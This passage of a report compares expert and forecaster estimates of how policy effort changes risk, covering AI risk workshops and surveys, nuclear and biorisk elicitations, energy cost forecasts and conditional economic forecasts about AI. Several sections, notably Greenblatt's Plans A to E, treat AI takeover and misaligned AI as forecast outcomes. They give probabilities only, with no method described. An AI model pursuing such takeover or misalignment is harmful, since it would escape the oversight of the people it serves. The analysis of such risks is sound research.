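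An older, smaller exercise produced larger numbers. In 2023 the forecasting website Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, brought about 20 forecasters and specialists together for two days. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*, reports that five or six people answered each question on average. One topic was recursive self-improvement, in which AI agents repeatedly improve the software that lets them act on their own. The median estimate was 90% if the law let AI models call themselves through their own programming interfaces, 67% if it didn't, and 60% if the United States also banned the open release of its most powerful models.

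The restriction on interfaces appears to do most of the work, lowering the probability by 23 points, while the ban adds only 7. But participants also gave the restriction a 7% chance of being law by 2027, and the two measures together a 5% chance. In five of every seven worlds with the restriction, then, the ban is in force as well. If the 67% is an average over all seven, the two worlds with the restriction alone must average

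(7 × 67% − 5 × 60%) / 2 = 84.5%.

On that reading, the restriction alone lowers the probability by only 5.5 points. Medians from such small groups may not be this consistent with each other, and some participants may have meant the restriction by itself. A government that wanted to pass only one of the two measures would need to know which they meant.

Danger may also have confounded the workshop's answers, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 worlds. Participants thought the United States was more likely to limit the computing power used in AI training by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first (30% compared with 10%). A participant who imagined strict AI laws may also have imagined an accident that led to them.

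### Effort in general

Other estimates assume different levels of effort without naming a policy. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. Experts rated the risks in their own areas under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue what they already do but add no further AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

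Experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. An event can reach the financial threshold without killing anyone, so these estimates can't be compared directly with those for nuclear catastrophe or extinction.

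Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The estimate for AI with dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and the estimate for competitive races between developers or states fell from 16.6% to 7%. The estimate for unemployment and inequality remained at 11%, as did the estimate for the concentration of power. Some experts explained that the companies building AI are also the best placed to profit from it, which technical safeguards would not change.

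Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigations short. They worried that a more specific one, such as a share of national income, would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. They acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies as a result. A drop of ten points is therefore an average over many imagined policy packages, rather than the estimated effect of one that a government could adopt.

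In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a personal estimate of one in six for the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. Such a catastrophe would destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through a collapse or dystopia from which it can't recover. Ord assumes that people will recognize the importance of these risks and take significant steps against them. If they carry on as usual, Ord thinks the risk is about twice as high, or one in three, and that a determined effort could remove almost all of it.

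In Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, effort makes a much larger difference. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes five levels of political will:

- Plan A: strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work.
- Plan B: the US government secures one to three years.
- Plan C: the leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months and uses it for safety.
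- Plan D: a small team inside a company works on safety with little support from the institution.
- Plan E: almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but recommends working mainly on Plans C and D. A scenario that would greatly reduce the risk is not necessarily the best one to work toward if little can be done to bring it about.

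Daniel Kokotajlo gives a 15% chance of total catastrophe under a verified slowdown. The slowdown comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt are both among its named authors, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, so their estimates aren't independent evidence of how well Plan A would work. The estimates are also for different outcomes, since a total catastrophe need not involve an AI takeover. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the scenario's authors put the chance of anything like the plan happening at 5–20%.

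### Ratios and percentage points

The table shows the effect of extra effort as a ratio and as a difference. The ratio is the risk with more effort divided by the risk with less, so 0.50 means that the extra effort halves the risk. The difference is the number of percentage points by which the extra effort lowers the risk.

| Source and respondents | Added effort | Risk with less effort | Risk with more effort | Ratio | Difference (points) |
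|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, 110 experts | Six nuclear policies | 5% | – | 0.50 | 2 |
| Same survey, 41 superforecasters | Six nuclear policies | 1% | – | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| Same superforecasters | Test-ban treaty ratified | 1% | – | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Same superforecasters | President's sole authority ended | 1% | – | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts | AI safeguards and screening of orders | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.32 | 0.85 |
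| Aldred, 5 or 6 people per question | Restriction on interfaces | 90% | 67% | 0.74 | 23 |
| Same workshop | Restriction and ban on open release | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 30 |
| Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts in all: dangerous capabilities | Pragmatic mitigations | 21.5% | 12% | 0.56 | 10 |
| Same survey: weapons and cyberattacks | Pragmatic mitigations | 21% | 12% | 0.57 | 9 |
| Same survey: competitive races | Pragmatic mitigations | 16.6% | 7% | 0.42 | 10 |
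| Same survey: misaligned AI | Pragmatic mitigations | 17% | 9% | 0.53 | 8 |
| Ord | Significant steps, compared with business as usual | 33% | 17% | 0.50 | 17 |
| Greenblatt | Plan A, compared with Plan E | 75% | 7% | 0.09 | 68 |

The figures from Saeri and colleagues are means, and those from the other surveys are medians. For the nuclear policies, Williams and colleagues report the median ratio and the median difference, so multiplying the original risk by the ratio does not give exactly the difference.

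The two measures can rank policies differently. Pragmatic mitigations reduce the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by more points than the risk from misaligned AI (9 compared with 8), but by a smaller share (43% compared with 47%), because the risk from weapons and cyberattacks started higher. Starting levels also explain why the risks from dangerous capabilities and competitive races both fell by about ten points, although mitigations removed 44% of one and 58% of the other.

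The superforecasters' nuclear estimates also change order. Ratifying the test-ban treaty has the better ratio, while ending the president's sole authority removes more percentage points of risk. Any one forecaster starts from the same risk for every policy and so must rank the policies the same way on both measures. The starting risk therefore can't explain the change, but the medians can still rank the policies differently. Suppose three forecasters put the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. They expect a treaty to cut that risk by 50%, 20% and 0%, respectively, and a law to cut it by 0%, 10% and 10%. The treaty has the larger median cut as a share of the risk (20% compared with 10%), but the law has the larger median cut in percentage points (0.1 compared with 0.05). The actual differences between the two policies are tiny, so the superforecasters' estimates give little reason to prefer either.

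A government deciding whether a policy is worth its cost needs to multiply the reduction in risk, in percentage points, by the harm at stake. Experts and superforecasters both estimate that the nuclear package would cut the risk by half or nearly half. But the experts expect a reduction of 2 points and the superforecasters 0.3, so the package is worth almost seven times as much on the experts' figures.

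However, the difference depends on the length of the period. The safeguards against epidemics remove 0.85 percentage points in a single year, which looks smaller than the 2 points from the nuclear package over two decades. If the yearly risks of 1.25% and 0.4% stayed constant for 21 years, they would accumulate to 23% and 8%, a difference of 15 points. The ratio of the lower risk to the higher would rise only from 0.32 to 0.35.

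Ratios are also less sensitive to mistakes about the overall level of risk. Ord warns that each of his estimates for particular risks could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, suspects that even this range is too narrow. Suppose Ord's total were also three times too high, making the real risk one in 18. If business as usual still doubled it, to one in nine, effort would remove 6 percentage points of risk instead of 17. But if the risk were three times as high as Ord thinks, it would be one in two, and the ratio couldn't hold because doubling the risk would make catastrophe certain.

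The ratio also changes if forecasters state the chance of a good outcome instead of the risk. The safeguards cut the risk of an epidemic by 68%, and the workshop's restriction on interfaces cut the risk of self-improvement by only 26%. But the safeguards raised the chance of avoiding an epidemic by less than 1%, from 98.75% to 99.6%, while the restriction more than tripled the chance of avoiding self-improvement, from 10% to 33%. Each measure's change in percentage points is the same either way.

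### Knowledge of policy or faith in effort

A respondent may expect a large effect because they understand how a policy works, or because they think effort usually helps with problems of this kind. The Delphi results look more like the second. The average severity rating fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, although the risks range from discrimination to weapons of mass destruction. The experts had no policy to examine, so they had little reason to expect effort to work much better against one risk than another.

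Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for why the chance of catastrophe fell furthest for the highest risks. Those risks may be easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or they may have had further to fall. The data aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply. For competitive races, the fall is large even as a ratio, so having further to fall is less likely to be the full explanation.

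Nuclear experts judged written policies and distinguished between them. Only 11% thought the crisis network would have no effect, compared with 42% for the treaty on bomb material. For ending the president's sole authority, 8% thought the change would raise the risk by slowing the American response in a crisis and weakening deterrence. Doubters of the crisis network pointed out that some states have failed to use the hotlines they already have. These reasons concern particular policies, which suggests that the experts relied on more than a general faith in effort.

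Even so, experts who read the same descriptions disagreed about how much the six policies together would reduce the risk. A quarter expected a cut of at least 80%, and another quarter expected 31% or less. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) traces similar uncertainty to disagreements about escalation, including which paths to it are most likely and how much the original crisis affects what follows. An expert who expects a nuclear war to begin with a misunderstanding will value a hotline more than one who expects a deliberate attack, even if both know exactly how the hotline works.

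Experts also expected a larger reduction in risk than superforecasters did from all six policies. Experts estimated that the crisis network would cut the risk by 25%, while superforecasters estimated 15%. For the AI risk assessment, the estimates were 20% and 7%. Experts may expect more because they know more about how such policies work. But people who believe that policy can prevent nuclear war are also more likely to spend their careers on nuclear policy, which would produce the same gap.

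Researchers could add a policy to the survey that should make almost no difference, such as renaming an existing hotline. Respondents who expect it to cut the risk by 10% are probably responding to the effort rather than its likely effect. Researchers could also check whether people who expect a lot from one policy expect a lot from unrelated ones. A strong correlation would suggest that a general outlook explains much of the variation in estimates.

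A single respondent's estimates can't be checked this way. Greenblatt's 7% and 75% both depend on one person's view of how hard the problem is and how much time helps. Another researcher who thinks the problem is easy might give 2% and 10%, and one who thinks it nearly hopeless might give 80% and 95%. Political will would seem to matter much less in both cases, even if all three researchers knew the same amount about politics. A world whose governments can cooperate for ten years would also differ in other ways from one with less political will, and those differences may explain some of the gap between Greenblatt's estimates.

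### When one person answers for both scenarios

In the nuclear, biorisk and Delphi surveys, the same people gave estimates with and without the added effort, so differences between people can't be mistaken for an effect of policy. But asking the same people twice also makes the purpose of the question obvious. Someone who has just given 21% under business as usual, and then reads about sensible mitigations, may feel that the second answer should be lower. Or people may anchor on their first answer and adjust it too little, which would make the gap between their answers too small.

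Forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues provide some evidence that hypothetical scenarios exaggerate how far estimates move, though these scenarios varied AI's usefulness instead of policy. Forecasters considered a repeat of the laboratory trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. In the real results, the success rate with AI was about 22 points below what the median forecaster had expected, slightly more than the 20-point gap in the hypothetical trial. The median estimate fell by only a third, and 30 of the 65 forecasters left theirs unchanged.

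People therefore seem to have reacted more strongly to imagined results than to real ones. The comparison isn't exact, because a failure with 2025 models is weaker evidence about the danger in 2028 than a success with 2026 models would be. Forecasters still expected the success rate to rise, to 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

The earlier biorisk survey supports the same conclusion. Its 1.5% estimate assumed that AI had matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters after that and got a median of 0.3%, even though their question covered a slightly wider set of outbreaks. Their respondents were mostly of different kinds, with 30 superforecasters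 among the 77, and some may not have known about the test or thought it important. But if the 1.5% had reliably predicted how people would respond, the later figure should probably have been higher.

An experiment could measure the exaggeration directly. Researchers would show half the respondents only the scenario with the policy and the other half only the scenario without it, then compare the gap between the groups with the gap people give when they answer both. Everyone could still answer both scenarios if the order were random. But the experiment would need many respondents. With about 55 nuclear experts in each half, and estimates that vary as widely as theirs, even a true halving of the risk could go undetected.

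## Energy technologies: forecasts under different research budgets

Forecasts of energy costs are easier to check than forecasts about nuclear war by 2045 or AI in 2050, whose outcomes are not yet known. From about 2007, several research teams asked specialists what solar panels, nuclear reactors, batteries and other technologies would cost if governments spent a low, middle or high amount on research. In these surveys, the research budget is the policy effort, and the outcome is a cost that analysts can later measure.

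Much of the evidence comes from three teams, based at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Harvard University and the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei, a research institute in Milan. *Future Costs of Key Low-Carbon Energy Technologies* (Baker, Bosetti and colleagues, 2015) combines 13 surveys covering solar power, nuclear power, liquid biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture at power plants. Between 114 and 119 experts took part, some in more than one survey.

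### Budgets and percentiles

*Future Prospects for Energy Technologies* (Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure for surveying experts. Researchers decide what the study is for, choose between interviews, mail and online forms, recruit experts, and write the questions. They try the questions on a few specialists before running the full survey. Each question has to define a quantity precisely enough that everyone would agree on its value once the target year arrives.

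The research budget was the most important condition, and each team set it differently. For solar power, the budgets in millions of 2010 dollars a year were:

| Team | Low | Middle | High | How the team chose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 25 | 140 | – | How many laboratories could use the money |
| Harvard | 205 | 409 | 4,091 | Middle is the experts' average recommendation, low is half of it, high is ten times it |
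| Milan | 171 | 257 | 342 | Low is recent European spending, middle is 1.5 times it, high is twice it |

The same label can therefore mean very different sums. The Massachusetts team's middle budget was smaller than either of the other teams' low budgets, and Harvard's high budget was 12 times Milan's. Baker and colleagues compared the surveys by label anyway, partly because they doubted that experts paid close attention to the amounts. An expert might give the same answer whether a budget doubled from $20 million to $40 million or from $200 million to $400 million. If so, the answers partly reflect a general belief that more money helps, much like the Delphi experts' expectations of unspecified AI safety measures.

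The Harvard and Milan teams asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the cost in 2030 under each budget. The Massachusetts team instead named specific targets and asked how likely the technology was to reach them by 2050.

All three teams warned experts about overconfidence. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016) report in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* that Harvard's online nuclear survey required experts to give the two extreme percentiles before the middle one. The experts then had to imagine ways the true cost could fall outside their range.

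### Making the surveys comparable

Baker and colleagues converted the answers to common units before merging them. For solar power they used the levelized cost, which is the total cost of building and running a plant over its lifetime divided by the electricity it produces. The Milan experts had estimated this directly. The other teams had asked about components, such as the price and efficiency of panels, so Baker and colleagues calculated it from those answers. They assumed that each panel would produce 12% of its maximum possible output over a year, a rather pessimistic figure.

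They also had to convert the Massachusetts forecasts from 2050 to 2030. They assumed that costs fall at a constant yearly rate m, which gives

c₂₀₃₀ = c₂₀₅₀ × e^(20m).

The value of m chosen for solar power is 0.0302, so the multiplier is 1.83, and a forecast of 10 cents for 2050 becomes 18.3 cents for 2030. This conversion would overstate the 2030 forecast of an expert who expected most of the fall to come before 2030.

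The last step was to average the probability distributions, giving each expert equal weight within a team and each team equal weight in the total. Experts on smaller teams therefore counted for more. Each of the three experts in the Massachusetts solar survey supplied a ninth of the combined forecast, while each of Harvard's seven supplied a twenty-first.

### What the experts expected from more money

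*Too early to pick winners* (Anadon, Baker and colleagues, 2016) reports that, in the merged results, the median cost of solar power in 2030 was 20% lower with the middle budget than with the low one, and another 20% lower with the high budget. The total reduction is 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Moving from the low to the middle budget also cut the median cost of nuclear power and both kinds of bioenergy by around 20%, and the cost of carbon capture by 40%.

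Another analysis of largely the same data found a much smaller effect. Verdolini and colleagues cite statistical work by Nemet and colleagues in which median cost is roughly 4% lower for solar power and 1% lower for nuclear under the high budget than under the low one. That work adjusts for differences between experts and surveys, whereas Baker and colleagues compared the medians of merged distributions. This difference in method doesn't obviously explain why Baker and colleagues' estimate for solar is nine times as large. The direction of the effect is consistent across studies, but anyone using its size needs to know which method produced it.

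Experts also expected each extra dollar to achieve less than the one before. In Harvard's solar survey, moving from the low to the middle budget adds $204 million a year, and moving from the middle to the high budget adds almost $3.7 billion. Even if both steps reduced the cost of solar power by the same amount, the second would cost about 18 times as much per year. The experts may have thought that good ideas run out, or that laboratories can use only so much money at once. In the second case, funding research for more years would work better than spending more each year. The surveys mostly varied yearly spending over a fixed period, so the answers can't show which explanation is right.

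The three teams disagreed about which technologies would benefit most from research money. Solar power showed the largest percentage improvement in Milan's results and the smallest in those from Massachusetts. Nuclear power showed the largest percentage improvement in the Massachusetts results and the smallest in Harvard's. Anadon and colleagues concluded that governments should spread their research money across many technologies, which is sensible if nobody can tell which team was right.

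Experts within a team disagreed too. Suppose two experts expect costs of 10 and 20 cents, each with a standard deviation of 2 cents. The variance of their combined distribution is 4 from their own uncertainty plus 25 from the distance between them, so disagreement accounts for 86% of it. Disagreement accounted for over half of the variance in most of the Harvard and Milan surveys, and for 72% to 81% in Harvard's solar survey, depending on the budget. Many experts gave ranges that hardly overlapped with their colleagues', so at least some of them were too confident.

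In Milan's solar survey, the share due to disagreement was 60% with the low budget and 17% with the high one. European experts may have been closer to a consensus. Baker and colleagues suggest that these experts, who estimated the levelized cost directly, may instead have anchored on published estimates of it. Few such estimates existed for the components in Harvard's survey.

### Interviews and employers

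Nemet and colleagues used 16 surveys and 169 experts to measure how survey design affects the answers. They defined each expert's uncertainty as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles divided by the median. If an expert's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 10, 15 and 25 cents, the uncertainty is (25 − 10) / 15 = 1. Experts interviewed in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered by mail or online, after adjustment for the technology, the budget and the expert's background.

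The ranges were wider mainly because the experts gave lower best-case costs, while their worst-case costs changed little. An interviewer may prompt people to consider breakthroughs they would otherwise miss. People who agree to a long interview may also already be more open to the possibility of breakthroughs. An experiment that randomly assigned experts to interviews or online forms could separate these two effects.

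Where experts worked affected their answers less consistently. Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than industry experts did. Their best-case cost estimates were lower than industry's for nuclear power but higher for biofuels. *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design and R&D assumptions* (2015), using answers from 65 experts on solar power, reports that neither employer nor nationality affected central estimates. A government therefore can't correct for self-interest simply by marking down industry experts' forecasts.

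### Solar power: the forecasts and the cost

The merged low-budget forecast for solar power in 2030 had a median of about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Applying the two 20% reductions gives the other figures.

| Research budget | Median forecast for 2030, cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Low | 17 |
| Middle | 14 |
| High | 11 |

Baker and colleagues compared the low-budget figure with costs in about 2013. Chinese solar panels then cost about 75 cents per watt of capacity, and on the Massachusetts team's assumptions the rest of the system added 73 cents, for a total of $1.48. Repaying that over 20 years at 10% interest takes 17.4 cents a year. One watt of capacity produces about 1.05 kilowatt-hours a year if it averages 12% of its maximum output, so the electricity costs about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

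On these assumptions, solar power had reached the low-budget median for 2030 about 17 years early. The forecast looks less mistaken with Harvard's higher estimate for the rest of the system, which puts the 2013 cost at 28 cents. The pessimistic figure for output matters less to the comparison. Verdolini and colleagues note that raising it from 12% to 18.5% would lower costs by about 35%, but both the forecasts and the actual cost would fall.

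The low budget is the fairest one to use here. Milan's version, $171 million a year, matched recent spending by European governments. The experts answered in about 2008 to 2010, so even a large rise in research funding right afterwards would have had little time to make panels cheaper by 2013.

The surveys' timing may also explain much of the error. Panel prices rose between 2004 and 2008 and then fell by a factor of about four by 2012, so many of the experts had recently seen costs go up. A forecast based on a longer record was much more optimistic. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) extended the trend in solar costs from 1977 to 2009 and forecast 6 cents for 2020 and 2 cents for 2030, with a typical error range of 0.4 to 11 cents for 2030. Its assumptions about sunlight and financing may differ from the surveys', but adjusting the surveys' 17 cents for higher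 output would only lower that figure to about 11.

Verdolini and colleagues allowed that the experts might be right about the long run and that the rapid fall in costs after 2010 might be a temporary deviation. This now looks less likely. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) cites recent studies in which many forecasts were still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

### Experts and models against the costs of 2019

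The most systematic check is *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021), which compares earlier expert forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. It also generates forecasts from four statistical models, using only the data available at the time. Some of these models assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, and others each time the total amount built doubles.

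The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. But both methods' median forecasts were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, a research center whose joint institute with another organization took part in the work.

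The sample is only six technologies, and their results are not independent. Meng and colleagues think policies and market forces across the energy sector probably caused the shared error. None of the forecasts was for more than ten years ahead, and some of the experts' ranges included the actual cost. The result is good evidence that these experts were overconfident and too pessimistic about progress in this period, but weaker evidence that models will always forecast better than experts.

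Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) concludes that experts surveyed in 2015 "got it wrong" about wind power costs, which fell faster than they expected. The survey asked 163 experts for low, median and high estimates of future costs, with a 10% chance that the true cost would be below the low estimate. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 2014 and 2019 costs fell by 28% to 36% for onshore wind and 28% to 49% for offshore wind. Both falls were far larger than the median expert had expected even in the low-cost case.

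Extending the historical trend would have done no better for onshore wind. Between 2014 and 2019, costs fell by 35% to 46% for each doubling of the amount built, two to four times the long-run rate. Low interest rates and cheap steel helped, but they account for only a small part of the forecast error. Wiser and colleagues also point to larger turbines and to competitive auctions, which put pressure on prices. The experts had expected the typical North American onshore turbine to grow from 1.9 megawatts in 2014 to 3.25 megawatts in 2030. By 2019, the typical turbine in the United States had reached 2.5 megawatts, which is 44% of the expected growth in 31% of the time.

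Wind experts with broad knowledge of the onshore market were more accurate than specialists in particular components, while the type of employer made no difference. The more accurate experts had also expected lower costs and given a wider spread between their low and median figures. Optimists were bound to score well because costs fell faster than almost anyone expected, so their success doesn't show that optimists will be more accurate next time. When Wiser and colleagues surveyed 140 experts in 2020, the new cost forecasts for 2050 were about half the earlier ones.

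Newer work tries to use experts for what they know best. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customizing. Researchers then use the record of similarly rated technologies to estimate how fast its cost will fall. When Sievert and colleagues tested this in 2024 on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The result is encouraging, but these technologies already had long records, and experts may rate a technology differently once they know that it became cheap. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that equally defensible models of electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, can give very different costs even when they assume the same rate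 of learning.

### What only one budget can test

Each technology followed only one budget path, so the comparisons test the forecast level of costs but not the estimated effect of funding. Suppose two experts both forecast a cost of 17 cents with a low budget, but with a high budget one forecasts 11 cents and the other 16. If the budget stays low and the cost falls to 8 cents, both are off by 9 cents, and the result doesn't show which expert was right about the effect of funding.

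Such a result wouldn't show that research funding was useless either. Factories might have grown faster than expected, or another country's research might have produced better panels. A larger budget could still have lowered the cost by a further 20%. But a 20% reduction saves only 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour when the cost is 8 cents, compared with 3.4 cents when it is 17. Experts who misjudge the cost can therefore mislead a government about the value of research, even if they are right about its proportional effect. The total benefit could still be larger than forecast, because people use more of a technology when it is cheap.

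Governments can't use the models that predicted costs better to estimate what extra research would achieve, because the models tested by Meng and colleagues use time or the amount built and don't include research budgets. Comparing technologies whose budgets rose with those whose budgets didn't would help somewhat, but governments may give more money to technologies that already look promising, which would confound the comparison.

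## Combining estimates across scenarios

The energy surveys produced a separate cost forecast for each research budget. To combine these into one forecast, an analyst must decide how likely each budget is and take a weighted average.

### The law of total probability

Statisticians call the rule behind this step the law of total probability:

P(good) = Σ P(scenario) × P(good | scenario).

In the earlier example of Ortiz and Lund, this gave 0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 77% = 68%.

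The rule works only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every case. Suppose an analyst uses the scenarios "rapid AI progress" (30% likely), "strict regulation" (40%) and "neither" (40%). These sum to 110% because the analyst has double-counted the 10% of futures that have both rapid progress and strict regulation. Without the third scenario, the list would miss 40% of futures.

The analyst can fix this by using all four combinations of rapid or slower progress with strict or looser regulation. But the number of questions grows quickly. With three levels of progress and three policies, every respondent must give nine conditional estimates. AI systems could answer nine questions almost as easily as one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but it puts conditional forecasts first on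 a list of what researchers still need to test.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

In their survey on the economic effects of AI, Karger and colleagues used three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI handles almost all five-day software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
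- Rapid: AI does years of research in months or days and outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe capabilities, not adoption. An ability counts only if AI has it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario a higher probability (45.0%) and the rapid one a slightly lower probability (12.6%). Individual forecasts varied widely. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

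Few possible futures would match any of these descriptions exactly. For example, AI might write prize-winning novels while robots still have trouble with dishwashers. Karger and colleagues therefore asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge to be the best overall match. Respondents gave a probability for each scenario, whereas LEAP's earlier question was about shares of the panel's vote. Apart from ties, each future now belongs to exactly one scenario, so the probabilities can sum to 100%.

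Assigning every possible future to the closest of three scenarios can bias the conditional forecasts. The probability of the "rapid" scenario includes worlds where AI goes far beyond the scenario's description, but a respondent asked to assume rapid progress will probably picture the world described. Suppose 10% of futures match the description and have a 10% risk of catastrophe, while another 4% go far beyond it and have a 40% risk. The correct conditional risk for the whole scenario is (10 × 10% + 4 × 40%) / 14 = 18.6%. A forecaster who considers only the description will answer 10%, so the scenario will add 1.4 percentage points to the total risk instead of 2.6.

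### How far medians can be averaged

Karger and colleagues also asked for unconditional forecasts, which makes it possible to compare them with the weighted average of the scenarios. For growth in labor productivity (output per hour worked) in the five years to 2050, the economists' medians were 2.0% a year with slow progress, 3.0% with moderate progress and 4.0% with rapid progress. The weighted average is

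0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 3.0 + 0.140 × 4.0 = 2.75.

Their unconditional median was 2.5%. The same calculation for some of the survey's other questions gives mixed results.

| Economists' median forecasts | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Stated unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Productivity growth to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
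| Productivity growth to 2050 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.75% | 2.5% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2050 | 25.0% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050 | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.0% |

A gap between the overall median and the weighted average of the scenario medians doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, because the law of total probability has an equivalent for means but not for medians. Someone who was certain of 2%, 3% and 4% growth in the three scenarios, and gave them the economists' weights, would have a mean of 2.75% and a median of 3%. The difference almost disappears when the possible outcomes within each scenario are spread widely and symmetrically around its median. With a standard deviation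 of 1.5 points in each scenario, the overall median would also be about 2.75%.

One person's unconditional median must lie between their lowest and highest conditional medians. If they give some weight to every scenario, it can equal the lowest only if all the conditional medians are the same, because otherwise more than half the probability would be above it. A single economist who gave the four answers in the second row, with the average weights, would therefore be contradicting themselves.

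But those four medians may come from four different economists. Suppose three economists all expect 2% growth with slow progress. With fast progress, they expect 2.5%, 4% and 5%, and they give fast progress a 40%, 10% and 10% chance, respectively. Their overall expectations are then 2.2%, 2.2% and 2.3%, with a median of 2.2%. Combining the average weight for fast progress (20%) with the median forecast for it (4%) gives 2.4%, even though each economist's forecasts are internally consistent.

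Rounding could also explain gaps of this size, since many people answer in half-point steps. Still, where the two figures in the table clearly differ, the unconditional forecast is closer to the slow scenario. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have anchored on the historical data in the survey's graphs. If that affected the unconditional forecasts most, the economists hadn't fully allowed for the AI progress they said they expected.

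### Answers that contradict each other

A stricter test uses each person's full range of outcomes. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and gives a median growth forecast of 5% if it happens. The chance of growth above 5% must then be at least 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%, so the economist's unconditional 90th percentile can't be below 5%. If the economist puts that percentile at 3.8%, at least one of the answers has to change.

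Karger and colleagues ran a similar test using variances. Let p be the probability of rapid progress, and let m and V be the mean and variance of the outcome. R stands for the rapid scenario, and S for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. Then

V = pV_R + (1 − p)V_S + p(1 − p)(m_R − m_S)².

The last term is the variance that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. Respondents gave percentiles for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario. From these, the researchers estimated everything except m_S and V_S, and could then solve for those two. Suppose the economist above has an unconditional mean of 2.5% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a rapid-scenario mean of 5% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The mean for the other scenarios must then be 1.875%, and their variance is −1.7. A variance can't be negative, so the forecasts are incoherent.

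Karger and colleagues report that 11% to 21% of economists' answers implied incoherent distributions, depending on the question and the year, but their appendix lists 6% to 16%. It lists up to 17% for superforecasters and 22% to 42% for the public. These failures remained after respondents had a chance to revise answers that failed simpler checks. Some may result from the shape the researchers had to assume for each person's distribution.

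A government that asks only for an unconditional forecast should be cautious, because trained economists often gave ranges too narrow to cover the futures they themselves considered possible.

### What economists disagree about

After removing the incoherent answers, Karger and colleagues used the remaining ones to test a claim by another researcher, Cunningham. In 2025, Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. The test divides the total variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts. For economic growth to 2030, the shares were:

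| | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

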